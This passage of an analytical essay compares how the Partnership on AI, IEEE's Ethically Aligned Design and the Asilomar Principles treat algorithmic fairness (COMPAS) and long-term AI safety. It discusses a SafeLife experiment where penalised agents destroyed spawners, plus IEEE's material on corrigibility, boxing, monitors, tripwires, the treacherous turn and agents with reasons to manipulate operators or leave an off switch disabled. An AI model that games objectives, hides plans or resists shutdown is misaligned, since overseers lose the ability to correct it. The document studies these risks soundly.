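The tenets commit members to trying, and most of their verbs are as mild as "endeavor". They include no duty to report, no outside inspection and no penalty. Three passages are still broad enough to cover both a risk score and a superintelligence, so it is worth asking what complying with them would require of a member.

In tenet 6, the Partnership promises to make AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy", and to ensure that it "operates within secure constraints". In the ordinary sense, a risk score is reliable if it gives the same rating whenever it receives the same answers. COMPAS could have met that standard and still made the unequal errors that ProPublica found. An advanced agent could be reliable in the sense that it never stops pursuing its goal, which would be dangerous if the goal is wrong. "Secure constraints" comes closest to the long-term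 concern because it suggests limits that a system cannot escape, but it could also describe a hospital keeping its diagnostic software behind a password.

The clause on human rights is stronger, because it commits members to "opposing" the development and use of AI that would violate them. Human-rights treaties forbid racial discrimination, so the clause implicitly covers fairness, but it gives no test for when a system discriminates. If Northpointe had been a member, it could have pointed to predictive parity and denied that COMPAS violated anyone's rights. With advanced agents, members might all agree that losing control of a superintelligence would violate human rights on an enormous scale, but disagree about whether a particular system will lead to that. The duty to oppose such a system has no effect until someone predicts the violation and persuades the other members.

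Tenet 7 gives a narrow purpose for making systems understandable, "explaining the technology", and does not mention challenging their results or controlling them. Paul Zilly needed to check and challenge his own score, but a simple formula would not guarantee that he could, because it can still be a trade secret. The operators of an advanced agent would instead want to understand it to find out whether it is hiding a plan and to stop it in time.

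The tenets rule out some conduct. A company that refused to answer any questions from the public, or that sold a system it admitted breached a human-rights treaty, could hardly claim to be trying to uphold them. Most companies would do neither openly. But a vendor whose system had unequal error rates, or a laboratory whose agent had behaved well so far, could honestly say that it upheld all eight.

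Such broad wording has some merit, because it let organisations with very different aims join. By April 2018 the board included representatives of Microsoft and Facebook as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation and OpenAI. The members could then try to agree on the details.

### How fairness and safety became separate groups

On 18 April 2018, Terah Lyons, the Partnership's founding executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives how the Partnership had organised this work. She had earlier helped to set up the White House initiative behind the 2016 workshops. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018) lists goals that are more specific than the tenets, which it includes as an appendix. One goal calls in a single sentence for best practices on "fairness and inclusivity" and on "containment, safety, and robustness".

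The Partnership divided work on this combined list among separate teams. It had six "thematic pillars" and set up its first working groups for three of them: labour and the economy; fair, transparent and accountable AI; and safety-critical AI. *The Partnership on AI* (Heer, 2018), a member's account of the fairness group, traces the three groups to a meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and surveys of the membership. Neither Lyons nor Heer gave a reason for separating fairness from safety.

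Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* lists two co-chairs for each group. Ed Felten, by then back at Princeton, and Verity Harding of DeepMind led the fairness group, which was to study how AI could undermine fairness, due process and civil liberties. It planned introductory papers, case studies, contests and outreach to under-represented communities. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft led the safety group. Its charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, describes safety as both "an urgent short-term question" and "a pressing longer-term question", and mentions neither bias nor general AI.

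The Partnership grouped present and longer-term safety together and treated fairness separately, whereas the National Science and Technology Council's White House report had linked fairness to the safety of present-day machines but not to the long-term concern. Felten played a leading part in both arrangements. If the council was right that fairness and safety are technically related, the Partnership's division made that relation harder to use.

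### What each group's work led to

The fairness group's best-known contribution is to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, released in April 2019. California had passed Senate Bill 10, which would bring risk scores into decisions about who stays in jail before trial. Partnership staff and some 30 to 40 member organisations responded with ten requirements that a jurisdiction should meet before using such tools.

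The report is much more precise than the tenets. Tenet 6 uses the word "reliable", while the report distinguishes between accuracy, validity and bias. An accurate tool gives the right answers for data its makers held back from the original dataset. A valid tool also reflects the real world. A tool can be accurate but not valid, for example if it predicts arrests and a judge takes the result as a prediction of crime. A biased tool gives probabilities that are systematically too high or too low for particular groups. The report also calls for independent review of the tools and their data, which the Leadership Conference had suggested to the White House in 2016.

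Most of the experts the Partnership consulted agreed that current tools were not ready for decisions to detain people without an individual hearing, but they disagreed about whether better tools ever could be. Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) advised policymakers either to avoid using the tools for decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet all ten requirements. Logan Koepke of Upturn said that, to his organisation's knowledge, no jurisdiction in the United States came close to meeting them.

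On the safety side, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presented a software test environment for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agent moves around a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area and one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns are worth nothing, so an agent that fills ten blue cells earns 30 points whether it leaves the green patterns alone or destroys them.

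To measure the damage, the researchers also ran each level without the agent and compared where the green cells tended to be across 1,000 successive board states from each run. The trained agents became competent at their tasks within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals, and then stopped improving. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalised the agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty helped somewhat on static boards, but with a large one the agents did almost nothing. On boards with "spawners", which keep producing new life, the penalty backfired because it led agents to destroy the spawners to stop them changing the board.

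Like COMPAS, SafeLife shows how a system can do well on its target while causing harm that the target leaves out. The maker of a risk score can measure the gap between groups and adjust the tool to reduce it. But the equivalent in SafeLife would be an explicit penalty for touching green cells, which Wainwright and Eckersley would regard as cheating. They wanted agents that avoid side effects nobody has listed in advance, because outside a game there are too many to list. The SafeLife paper does not mention fairness, though comparing the two problems might have helped people working on either one. Eckersley was in a good position to compare them. In September 2018 the Partnership on AI announced him as its director of research, and *Peter Eckersley's homepage* describes how "we convened" the experts for the criminal justice report.

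SafeLife did prove useful for the long-term concern. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used it to test a method that rewards an agent both for doing its task and for preserving its ability to achieve an unrelated goal, on the idea that an agent that keeps other options open will do less damage. A grid of cells is a long way from a superintelligence, but unlike a comparison of error rates, the test involves agents that act.

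The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in November 2020, is the only one of the three projects that covered fairness and safety together. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a searchable collection of more than 1,000 reports on cases where intelligent systems caused "safety, fairness, or other real world problems". Its entries include the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 and the arrest of a man after a social network translated his "good morning" as "attack them". McGregor took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped to make flying much safer. He thanked ABOUT ML, a documentation project in the Partnership's fairness programme, for sponsoring the work, and the Partnership lists the database on its *Safety Critical AI* page.

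McGregor explained why the Partnership found it easier to collect facts than to set rules. In 2018 Google announced a contest to reduce bias in image recognition, and the fairness group considered endorsing it. Members could not agree because some questioned whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. The database avoids such disputes by letting each organisation add its own labels to the same incidents.

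### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020. It had joined about a year earlier, warning in its *Artificial intelligence* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and need binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

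The membership explains why. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) points out that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans. All of them belonged to the Partnership, whose members oppose AI that violates human rights. The tenets provide no way to decide which of them was right.

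Lyons answered that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had only two years of programme work behind it. She said it had not taken a position on facial recognition because it chose case by case where it could have the most effect. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made incremental changes, and mentioned Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect faked videos. She declined to name the companies involved in the work on fairness, so outsiders could not check that part of her answer. Later events partly support her. According to the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, Google DeepMind in 2022 adopted the Partnership's recommendations on sourcing data enrichment, the human work of preparing and labelling data. This changed company practice, but much less than Access Now had wanted.

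### Foundation models and agents, 2023–2026

The Partnership's safety work then moved on to more capable systems. In 2023 it released guidance for foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The guidance came out before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* notes that it covered both open and closed releases of advanced models.

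By 2025 the Partnership on AI was addressing AI agents. Its *Our Resources* page summarises a report on detecting agents' failures in real time. The report argues that agents need new forms of monitoring because they can change their surroundings, and that the need depends on the stakes, whether the action can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do. For example, an agent that drafts a letter can wait for a human to read it, but one that deletes a database may need to be stopped immediately. Another report, featured on the Partnership's home page, found that the software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

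These criteria could also have applied to the fairness concern, since a jail sentence is a high-stakes action and time served cannot be returned. But the report's four central claims do not mention unequal treatment, and the fairness programme has become harder to find. An earlier menu on the Partnership on AI website lists fairness and "Safety-Critical AI" as separate programmes. The menu on the site's *AI Incident Database* page, marked 2026, lists "AI Safety" but has no fairness programme and no link to the tenets. A website menu is weak evidence, and work on fairness may well continue under other headings.

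In its tenth year, the Partnership also announced an annual report on whether organisations' declared actions on responsible AI produce results. It said the field needs evidence that commitments are "being kept", which the tenets had never required members to provide.

### The tenets and the organisation under the test

The tenets use the same wording to cover deployed algorithms and future agents. Nothing in them is specific to bias or superintelligence. The privacy clause is more specific, but removing it would not change the other clauses.

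The organisation has mostly dealt with the two concerns separately. The ten requirements for risk scores, from its fairness group, and SafeLife, from its safety group, would each have been the same without the other group.

The database, by contrast, integrates the fairness concern with the safety of present-day machines, as the White House report had tried to do. In one of its incidents, a camera system in China recognised a woman's face in an advertisement on the side of a bus and publicly shamed her for jaywalking. McGregor used the case to advise engineers who build self-driving cars that a picture of a person can fool a car too, so their safety tests must include such pictures. The advice for a machine that could kill someone therefore depends on a mistake by a deployed surveillance algorithm. The database does less for the long-term concern, since it records past failures and could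 include a treacherous turn only after it had happened.

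## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (December 2016) gave superintelligence its own chapter, which neither the White House nor the Partnership on AI had done. The report is 136 pages long, and specialists wrote each part. The chapter "Embedding Values into Autonomous Intelligent Systems" covers bias against groups, while "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)" covers systems that people might fail to control. With so much space and expertise, the drafters had a good opportunity to explain how the two concerns relate.

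### Eight committees, eight chapters

Ethically Aligned Design came from the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme of IEEE's standards body. More than a hundred people from universities, companies and governments took part, most of them from North America and Europe. They formed eight committees, each of which wrote a chapter. Six of the chapters deal with general principles, design methods, personal data, autonomous weapons, economics and law.

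In all eight chapters, a committee states an issue, gives some background and makes a "candidate recommendation", often with a reading list. IEEE chose the word "candidate" deliberately, warning that members might not have reached final agreement on their own chapter and that the document was neither a code of conduct nor an IEEE standard. Nobody had promised to follow *Ethically Aligned Design*, whereas members of the Partnership on AI had said they would try to uphold its tenets.

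Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, recalled "a very demanding timetable" in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The committees met mostly by phone, apart from a gathering in The Hague at the end of August. They did not settle on a name for their subject, which one committee called "autonomous intelligent systems", another "AI systems", and several "AI/AS".

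### Norms for a particular community

The committee on embedding values started from the problem that nobody knows how to represent a value such as dignity in a computer. Norms are easier to represent because they are, in IEEE's words, "instructions to act in defined ways in defined contexts". A robot that followed enough of a community's norms would reflect the community's values even if nothing in its code corresponded to those values. The committee therefore proposed three steps: identify the norms of the community a system will serve, build them into the system, and test whether it follows them.

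The first step rules out a universal list of norms, because communities differ and, within one community, a self-driving car needs different norms from a hospital robot. A company that sold 20 kinds of machine in 50 communities might need as many as 1,000 sets of norms. The committee wanted researchers to document these sets so that designers could use them.

Norms also conflict, a problem the committee called "moral overload". It advised designers to favour the values shared by "the larger stakeholder groups" and to write down their reasons. This advice is risky for minorities. In the invented example of the real-name service, a designer who followed it could keep a rule that wrongly flags more than a third of the minority and almost nobody in the majority. The committee asked designers to pay "special attention" to vulnerable groups when setting priorities, but it didn't explain how to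 weigh those groups' interests against the wishes of everyone else.

Ethically Aligned Design traced bias to how a system senses people, how it responds to them and even how it looks. A robot may be designed as if everybody had two arms, and face recognition trained only on white faces may fail for other people. The report also cited a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. It recommended that designers learn where bias comes from and involve members of affected groups at every stage from design to marketing.

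The committee did not propose a way to measure bias, such as comparing error rates. It was also thinking mostly of people who use a machine or work beside it, rather than people like Paul Zilly, on whom a court used COMPAS. The chapter on design methods comes closer to his case, since it suggests that policymakers could withhold some licences from a bank that cannot explain its loan decisions to customers.

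The committee was firmer on outside evaluation. It pointed out that even a system's programmers often cannot guarantee that its behaviour matches the intended values, and that the public often cannot see the training data. It went further than the White House report by recommending that regulators, users and developers together define a minimum level of value alignment that systems would have to meet before deployment and that a third party could check.

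### Safety that is hard to add later

The committee on general AI and superintelligence started from the claim that unintended behaviour "becomes increasingly dangerous" as systems become more capable. It considered a system more capable if it could optimise more complex objective functions (formal statements of what the system should achieve), with more autonomy and in more domains. The danger grows because a more capable system pursues a badly stated objective more effectively and in more domains. The committee also relied on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and similar work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

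IEEE therefore asked research teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grow. It recommended that they help solve the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", make a system's reasoning understandable to its operators, and test risky systems in secure environments, a practice known as boxing. It also asked them to make sure that systems fail gracefully in unfamiliar conditions, and to build corrigible systems, which would help their operators shut them down or modify them if that is difficult.

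The committee next warns that developers may find it hard to add safety to a finished system. Its first example is the human brain. Natural selection produced the brain by hill climbing, keeping small changes that worked better than what came before, and nothing in that process made the brain easy to understand. Rebuilding a brain so that it could be trusted with unchecked power would be a huge task. An AI system built by brute-force search might be just as hard to correct.

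The second example is the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. Suppose a program reserves eight bytes for a first name and somebody enters "Margaret", which needs nine bytes including the zero. A copying routine that doesn't check the available space writes the ninth byte into adjacent memory. An attacker can enter a much longer name and overwrite whatever is stored there. If the length came first, the routine could easily compare it with the available space before copying anything. The designers of C wanted to save memory and keep the language elegant, but IEEE noted that the resulting attacks were still among the most damaging in computing.

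The comparison supports early attention to safety, but it makes the options available in 2016 look better than they were. The designers of C had a known alternative, whereas AI researchers did not know how to build a highly capable agent that would reliably accept correction. The committee therefore could not tell teams which method would produce an "easily aligned" system, though it urged them to choose one that would.

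*Ethically Aligned Design* offered a rule of thumb that a system is "safe by design" if the precautions around it would be unnecessary when everything went to plan. A system does not qualify if it has strong reasons to manipulate its operators and is prevented from doing so only by limits on its actions. The committee also wanted teams to use boxes, monitors and tripwires, but as a backup.

The committee also recommended that organisations set up review boards of impartial experts to follow each project from its beginning. A project would get a special review if, for example, its system greatly exceeded expectations, improved itself rapidly or failed to accept correction. Researchers should share safety work across companies and borders, and be able to raise concerns about their own laboratory without retribution. The committee was less sure about sharing other research, whose disclosure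 might carry risks. It also urged developers to adopt Bostrom's common good principle, that superintelligence should benefit all humanity.

### One member in common

| | Embedding values | General AI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Members listed | 25 | 6 |
| Co-chairs | AJung Moon, Open Roboethics initiative; Francesca Rossi, University of Padova and IBM | Malo Bourgon, MIRI; Richard Mallah, Future of Life Institute |
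| Main literature | Robot ethics, human–robot interaction, disability studies | Bostrom, "Concrete Problems", work on corrigibility and confinement |
| What a system should fit | The norms of the community it serves | The interests of its operators |
| Who reviews it | Third parties such as regulators | Boards set up by the developer's organisation |

Bourgon sat on both committees. The larger one also included Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Stephen Cave, director of a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence. Rossi was on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. So the people writing about bias had colleagues who knew the long-term concern well. The smaller committee had less knowledge of bias to draw on, since none of its six members came from an organisation working on discrimination or civil rights. One of the six, Paul Christiano,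 co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

The two chapters cite no works in common. Both recommend a "common good principle", but they mean different principles by it. The committee on embedding values took its version from a 1992 article on ethics by Manuel Velasquez and colleagues, and offered it as a way to settle differences between stakeholders. The other committee meant Bostrom's.

### What "alignment" means in each chapter

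"Alignment" is a more important word that the two committees shared. The committee on embedding values wanted machines to fit a community's norms, and preferred the term "compatibility" because people expect some things of machines that they don't expect of each other. The committee on superintelligence wrote of aligning systems "with the interests of the operators".

These aims can diverge. For COMPAS, the operators were court officials, while the community included the defendants. A tool could give officials what they wanted and still make the unequal errors that ProPublica found. The committee on superintelligence recognized a similar danger, since it also wanted systems that would turn out well regardless of the research team's "moral fortitude." It did not explain how a system could accept modification by any operator and still produce good results under a bad operator.

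The method for embedding values is also hard to apply to general AI. Its first step requires designers to identify a community and a task. General AI would have no single task, and if its developers offered it everywhere, they would have no single community whose norms they could study. Bostrom's principle refers to "widely shared ethical ideals", while the committee on embedding values thought a universal set of norms unrealistic. The two positions are compatible if a general system could learn local norms wherever it worked and respect a short list of ideals that nearly everyone accepts, but neither committee said this.

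The testing methods differ for a related reason. The committee on embedding values wanted to judge systems partly by whether people approve of and trust them, both in test zones and after release. This is sensible for a hospital robot, but not for an agent capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn. The other committee said that developers must understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour when it moves from "a small testing environment to a large world". That requirement would have usefully corrected the first chapter's tests.

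The committee on embedding values cited studies showing that people willingly follow even strange requests from robots. The chapter on superintelligence does not mention this evidence, but it matters there too, because shutdown by an operator is a safeguard only if the operator is prepared to disagree with the machine.

### Four places where the drafters nearly made a connection

The committee behind the general principles meant them to apply to "all types" of AI and autonomous systems. Its members included three researchers connected with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or its sister centre on the future of intelligence. But the examples of types are care robots, driverless cars, medical diagnosis systems, personal assistants and chatbots, and include neither risk scores nor general AI.

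One of these principles is transparency, which means that people can discover how and why a system made a decision. According to IEEE, users need to understand a system to trust it, certifiers need to inspect it, and investigators and courts need to reconstruct accidents. The committee put an article by MIRI first on the reading list. It also suggested a button that makes a household robot explain its last action, and a recorder like those in aircraft. These devices would help a defendant or an accident investigator, but a recording is no use if nobody survives the disaster, and in the chapter on superintelligence IEEE asked for understanding in advance.

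A second principle, responsibility, contains a more promising idea. Producers and users would register their systems and record details including the intended use, the training data and the "optimization goal/loss function/reward function". For a risk score, an entry could show that the tool predicts arrests instead of crimes. For the robot vacuum cleaner, it would show that the reward depends on the amount of dirt collected, and an inspector could spot the flaw before the robot emptied its container onto the floor. A single register would serve both concerns, although it would work less well for an advanced agent that had learned a goal different from the one its developers registered. The committee presented the register only as a way to settle who is responsible and did not explain how it could serve both concerns.

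The third near-connection concerns vulnerability. In its discussion of bias, IEEE extended the term "vulnerable" beyond children, prisoners or ethnic minorities to anyone at a disadvantage beside a machine, such as a passenger in a self-driving car or a factory worker next to a 400-pound robot. It said that more vulnerable users would probably require stricter criteria for trusting a system. By the same reasoning, everybody would be vulnerable beside a superintelligence and the criteria for releasing one should be the strictest of all, but the committee did not take this further step.

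The fourth is review. The chapter on design methods proposes ethics committees for both research and products, and an independent international body to check products before and after release. The body would certify a system only if it were "safe and ethically sound". The review boards proposed for advanced AI might lack this independence, since the developers' own organisations would set them up. However, the proposal for those boards includes a useful list of events during development that would trigger a new review, which the proposal for the international body lacks. The chapters do not refer to each other on review, and the examples given for the international body are parking software for cars and a companion robot that is supposed to watch children.

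Two chapters of Ethically Aligned Design differ on human oversight. The committee on law held that designers of machines meant for convenience, such as driverless cars, should not have to provide for it, because it would defeat the machines' purpose. The committee on superintelligence wanted operators always to be able to intervene. Both may be right, since a car can drive without supervision and still have a working off switch, but the document does not reconcile the two positions.

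### Version 2 and its critics

The IEEE released version 2 in December 2017, after a round of public comments, and kept the chapter on superintelligence. According to the outline in Explore AI Ethics' *Guidelines* (2017), the opening issue now referred to "A/IS", for autonomous and intelligent systems, instead of "AI systems". The outline's headings on design methods use the same abbreviation, so the vocabulary had become more uniform. The new heading also described capability in terms of how autonomously a system could "perform", and no longer mentioned objective functions. This was a loss, because the argument about unintended behaviour depends on systems pursuing a badly stated objective.

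The IEEE published the many responses to Version 2 exactly as it received them. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* lists contributors including Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the free-expression group Article 19, the AI company GoodAI and more than a dozen groups of engineering students from the University of Virginia.

Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, asked why the document had no section on the ethics of classification and recommended the work of Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University. She also wanted an end to imagery of robots taking over, and said that experience with sustainability had shown that fear does not work. She did not dispute the technical warnings. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, listed industries from banking to tobacco in which self-regulation had failed, and asked the IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks.

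The engineer Emil Vlad commented on both chapters. He proposed treating autonomous systems as a kind of automated system, so that engineers could build on decades of safety practice. He cited a railway engineering principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. His proposal resembles the AAAI's view of the control problem and has the same weakness, because railway signals never had a reason to stop their operators from switching them off, as a future intelligent agent might.

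Vlad also wanted engineers to make systems as ethically neutral as possible, like a knife, and let users set the values. That would make products easier to adapt to different communities, but it would shift responsibility to users who may be prejudiced or reckless. The proposal is almost the opposite of the committee's wish for systems that produce good outcomes regardless of who runs them.

His comment on the chapter on superintelligence was the most useful. In IEEE's file he wrote that engineers often fail to build in safety from the start because competition leaves their managers short of time and money. He recommended laws that make companies pay for the risks and accidents they cause. If the industry could not manage even basic safety, he asked, how would it manage "more general ethics values"? A company in a hurry may skip both the comparison of error rates and the tests for shutdown,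 which is a reason to treat the two concerns together. However, a liability rule would help more with the comparison of error rates, because courts can order compensation for a wrongly rated defendant but might not be able to do so after people lose control of a superintelligence.

### Separate standards for bias and fail-safe design

The Global Initiative also proposed standards projects, which can affect industry more directly than the document because companies can build to a standard and buyers can demand it. Version 1 listed three approved projects: P7000 on ethical concerns in system design, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. By version 2, IEEE's list had reached P7010 and included P7003, "Algorithmic Bias Considerations", and P7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

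The IEEE has since completed both standards. IEEE 7003-2024 sets out how developers can identify, document and reduce bias over the life of an algorithm. IEEE 7009-2024 covers designing and testing the mechanisms that bring a system to a safe state when something goes wrong.

Fail-safe design is the closer of the two to the long-term concern, but it addresses only part of it. The committee on superintelligence had classed boxes, tripwires and monitors as fail-safes and did not want developers to depend on them. Testing that a warehouse robot stops when someone presses the button cannot show that a much more capable agent would leave the button working. Vlad had also pointed out that some systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft's flight management system has to keep operating, perhaps in a reduced mode, because a complete shutdown could cause an accident.

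P7001 was the better candidate for covering both concerns. In version 1, the committee on general principles had asked for standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", which could in theory include one level for a person challenging a score and another for an operator looking for hidden plans. The committee named users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the wider public as audiences, but not researchers trying to predict the behaviour of a system more capable than themselves.

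### The First Edition without superintelligence

In 2019 the IEEE published what it called the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, after a three-year process. Thousands of experts gave feedback during that process, according to The Institute's *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019). The First Edition omits the earlier chapter on superintelligence but keeps the one on embedding values, which is now 29 pages, about twice as long as in version 1.

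The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* states in its acknowledgements that three committees' chapters were omitted "for timing reasons": those on superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality, which includes virtual reality. The IEEE thanked Bourgon and Mallah for their leadership and said that the chapters could appear later in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once they had passed review. The official reason is more believable than a wish to avoid controversy because virtual reality was not a controversial subject, although the other two certainly were. The IEEE did not say that superintelligence mattered less than bias, so the omission does not count as subordination.

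The omission also tests whether the rest of the document depended on the missing chapter, and the IEEE needed no bridging text to replace it. The committees had revised a great deal since 2016, so not every change results from the omission, but the First Edition's summary of embedding values still starts from version 1's argument that machines in human communities must follow those communities' norms. Its executive summary warns about privacy, discrimination, lost skills and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", but not about losing control of advanced AI.

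Likewise, removing the material on bias from Version 1 would not require any change to the superintelligence chapter's arguments about capability, brains and the language C. *Ethically Aligned Design* therefore lists the two concerns side by side without integrating them, and the words "alignment" and "transparency" make them look more closely related than they are. A committee could have used either the register of systems or the wider definition of vulnerability to connect them by adding a few sentences of explanation.

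## The Asilomar AI Principles

IEEE's committees worked mostly by phone and wrote about bias and superintelligence in separate chapters. In January 2017, a month after they published their first version, the Future of Life Institute brought people who worked on both subjects to Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The Institute, which had released the open letter of 2015, wanted a statement that the whole field could support. The resulting principles are short enough to read in five minutes, so any connection between the two concerns has to fit into a sentence or two.

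### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were developed. The organisers first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.

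At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft. They improved some principles, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of them supported it, a threshold that favours wording few people would reject.

Patrick Lin, a participant who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, praised the list to the Future of Life Institute as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. But a medical meta-analysis combines many studies of one question, and the organisers had combined opinions on many questions. Participants also judged the principles one at a time, so they could support one about courts and another about superintelligence without considering whether the two were related.

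### The wording

| Heading | Principles | Wording about more capable AI | Wording closest to the fairness concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Issues | 1–5 | "future AI systems" (2) | "more fair and efficient" legal systems (2) |
| Ethics and Values | 6–18 | "advanced" (9), "highly autonomous" (10), "highly advanced" (17) | Explanations in court (8), dignity and rights (11) |
| Longer-term Issues | 19–23 | All five | Risks in general (21) |

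The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) do not contain the words "bias" or "discrimination." "Fair" appears once, in a list of research questions under principle 2, in a question about updating the legal system to keep pace with AI. It describes the legal system rather than AI.

Principle 8 is the most relevant to the dispute over COMPAS. Under it, any involvement of an autonomous system in a judicial decision should come with "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". Northpointe might have replied that COMPAS was not autonomous, since it produced a number and a judge made the decision. If the principle did apply, Northpointe would have had to show some authority how Paul Zilly's answers led to his scores, which would have been an improvement on keeping the calculation secret. But it would not have revealed the unequal error rates that ProPublica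 found. Those appear only across thousands of scores, so an auditor could approve the explanation of each score without noticing them.

The wording also leaves many legal questions unanswered. The news site Mind Matters (2021) asked who counts as "competent", what standard of review applies, and whether reviewers would presume the system to be correct, as federal courts did with federal agencies' decisions. A reviewer who presumes this will rarely overturn a score.

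Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal who signed the principles, raised a different doubt in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017). He warned that a strict duty to explain decisions could end up "barring machine learning from publicly used systems", because researchers may be unable to explain some systems in the way people would like. He still thought that complexity must not become "a tool for abusing minorities", which is closer to the fairness concern than anything in the principles. Comparing error rates would solve part of his problem, because an auditor can count a system's mistakes for each group without explaining them.

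Another gap is in principle 12, which gives people rights over "the data they generate". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the principles, points out that this excludes data others collect about them. Officials filled in some COMPAS answers from criminal records, so principle 12 would not have given a defendant the right to see or correct those answers.

Three of the principles on ethics address the long-term concern, although the headings suggest that it starts at principle 19. Principle 9 makes the designers of "advanced AI systems" responsible for helping to shape their moral implications. A company that sells a simple risk score could argue that this does not apply to its product, though it is hard to see why the product's designers should have less responsibility. Principle 10 requires value alignment only for "highly autonomous" systems. Under principle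 17, people who control "highly advanced" AI should use the power it gives them to improve civic life and not to subvert it.

Principles 10 and 11 come close to connecting concerns about deployed algorithms with those about future agents. Principle 10 calls for highly autonomous systems to align with human values. Principle 11, "Human Values", covers all AI systems, which should be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". The text doesn't identify these ideals as the values meant in principle 10. If it did, the principle about future agents would cover rights, including by implication the right not to suffer discrimination. The technology news site Gizmodo conflated the two principles and called principle 11 "value alignment". Lin told Gizmodo that participants often talked about alignment but rarely asked which values they had in mind.

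Principle 21 puts all risks on one scale by calling for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", especially for catastrophic or existential risks. Expected impact is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty risk score is certain to cause the wrongful detention of 50,000 people over ten years. A one in 100,000 chance that AI will kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 has an expected toll of 75,000 deaths. Under principle 21, the extinction risk would deserve more effort, even if a wrongful detention counted as heavily as a death. With that same weighting, if the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected toll would be 7,500 deaths and the faulty risk score would deserve more effort.

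Nobody in 2017 could tell those two probabilities apart, so the principle provides a common measure for the two concerns but no usable result. It also leaves out how much good the effort would do. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with an obvious remedy, such as withdrawing the risk score.

The last principle comes almost word for word from Bostrom. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on his book, gives his common good principle from page 254, which is that developers should create superintelligence only to benefit everyone and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar drafters swapped the two conditions and added "rather than one state or organization".

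The addition suits the argument behind the principle. If several projects are close to building superintelligence and the first will gain enormously, each has a reason to neglect safety to win. Bostrom wanted the competitors to agree early to share the benefits, while none of them knew who would gain most from the agreement. Under Principle 5, in the list of research issues, teams in such a race should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". One member of the reading group objected that everybody would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage. The Asilomar drafters had no answer to this objection, since they gave nobody the power to make the leader keep its promise.

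### What signatories said about present and future systems

Ariel Conn, who wrote for the Institute, interviewed signatories about individual principles in the weeks after the conference. Several gave reasons not found in the text of the principles for connecting present and future systems.

Francesca Rossi, who had co-chaired IEEE's committee on embedding values, called principle 10 "the one closest to my heart" but said it was too narrow. In *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017), she said that it should also apply where "the human is the final decision maker". She thought researchers needed to solve value alignment for the systems that already worked with doctors and other professionals, whatever the researchers believed about superintelligence. With her change, principle 10 would cover COMPAS. However, she wanted a system's values to match those of the person working with it, who in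 this case is the judge. Defendants would therefore gain little unless the principle also required the tool to respect their interests.
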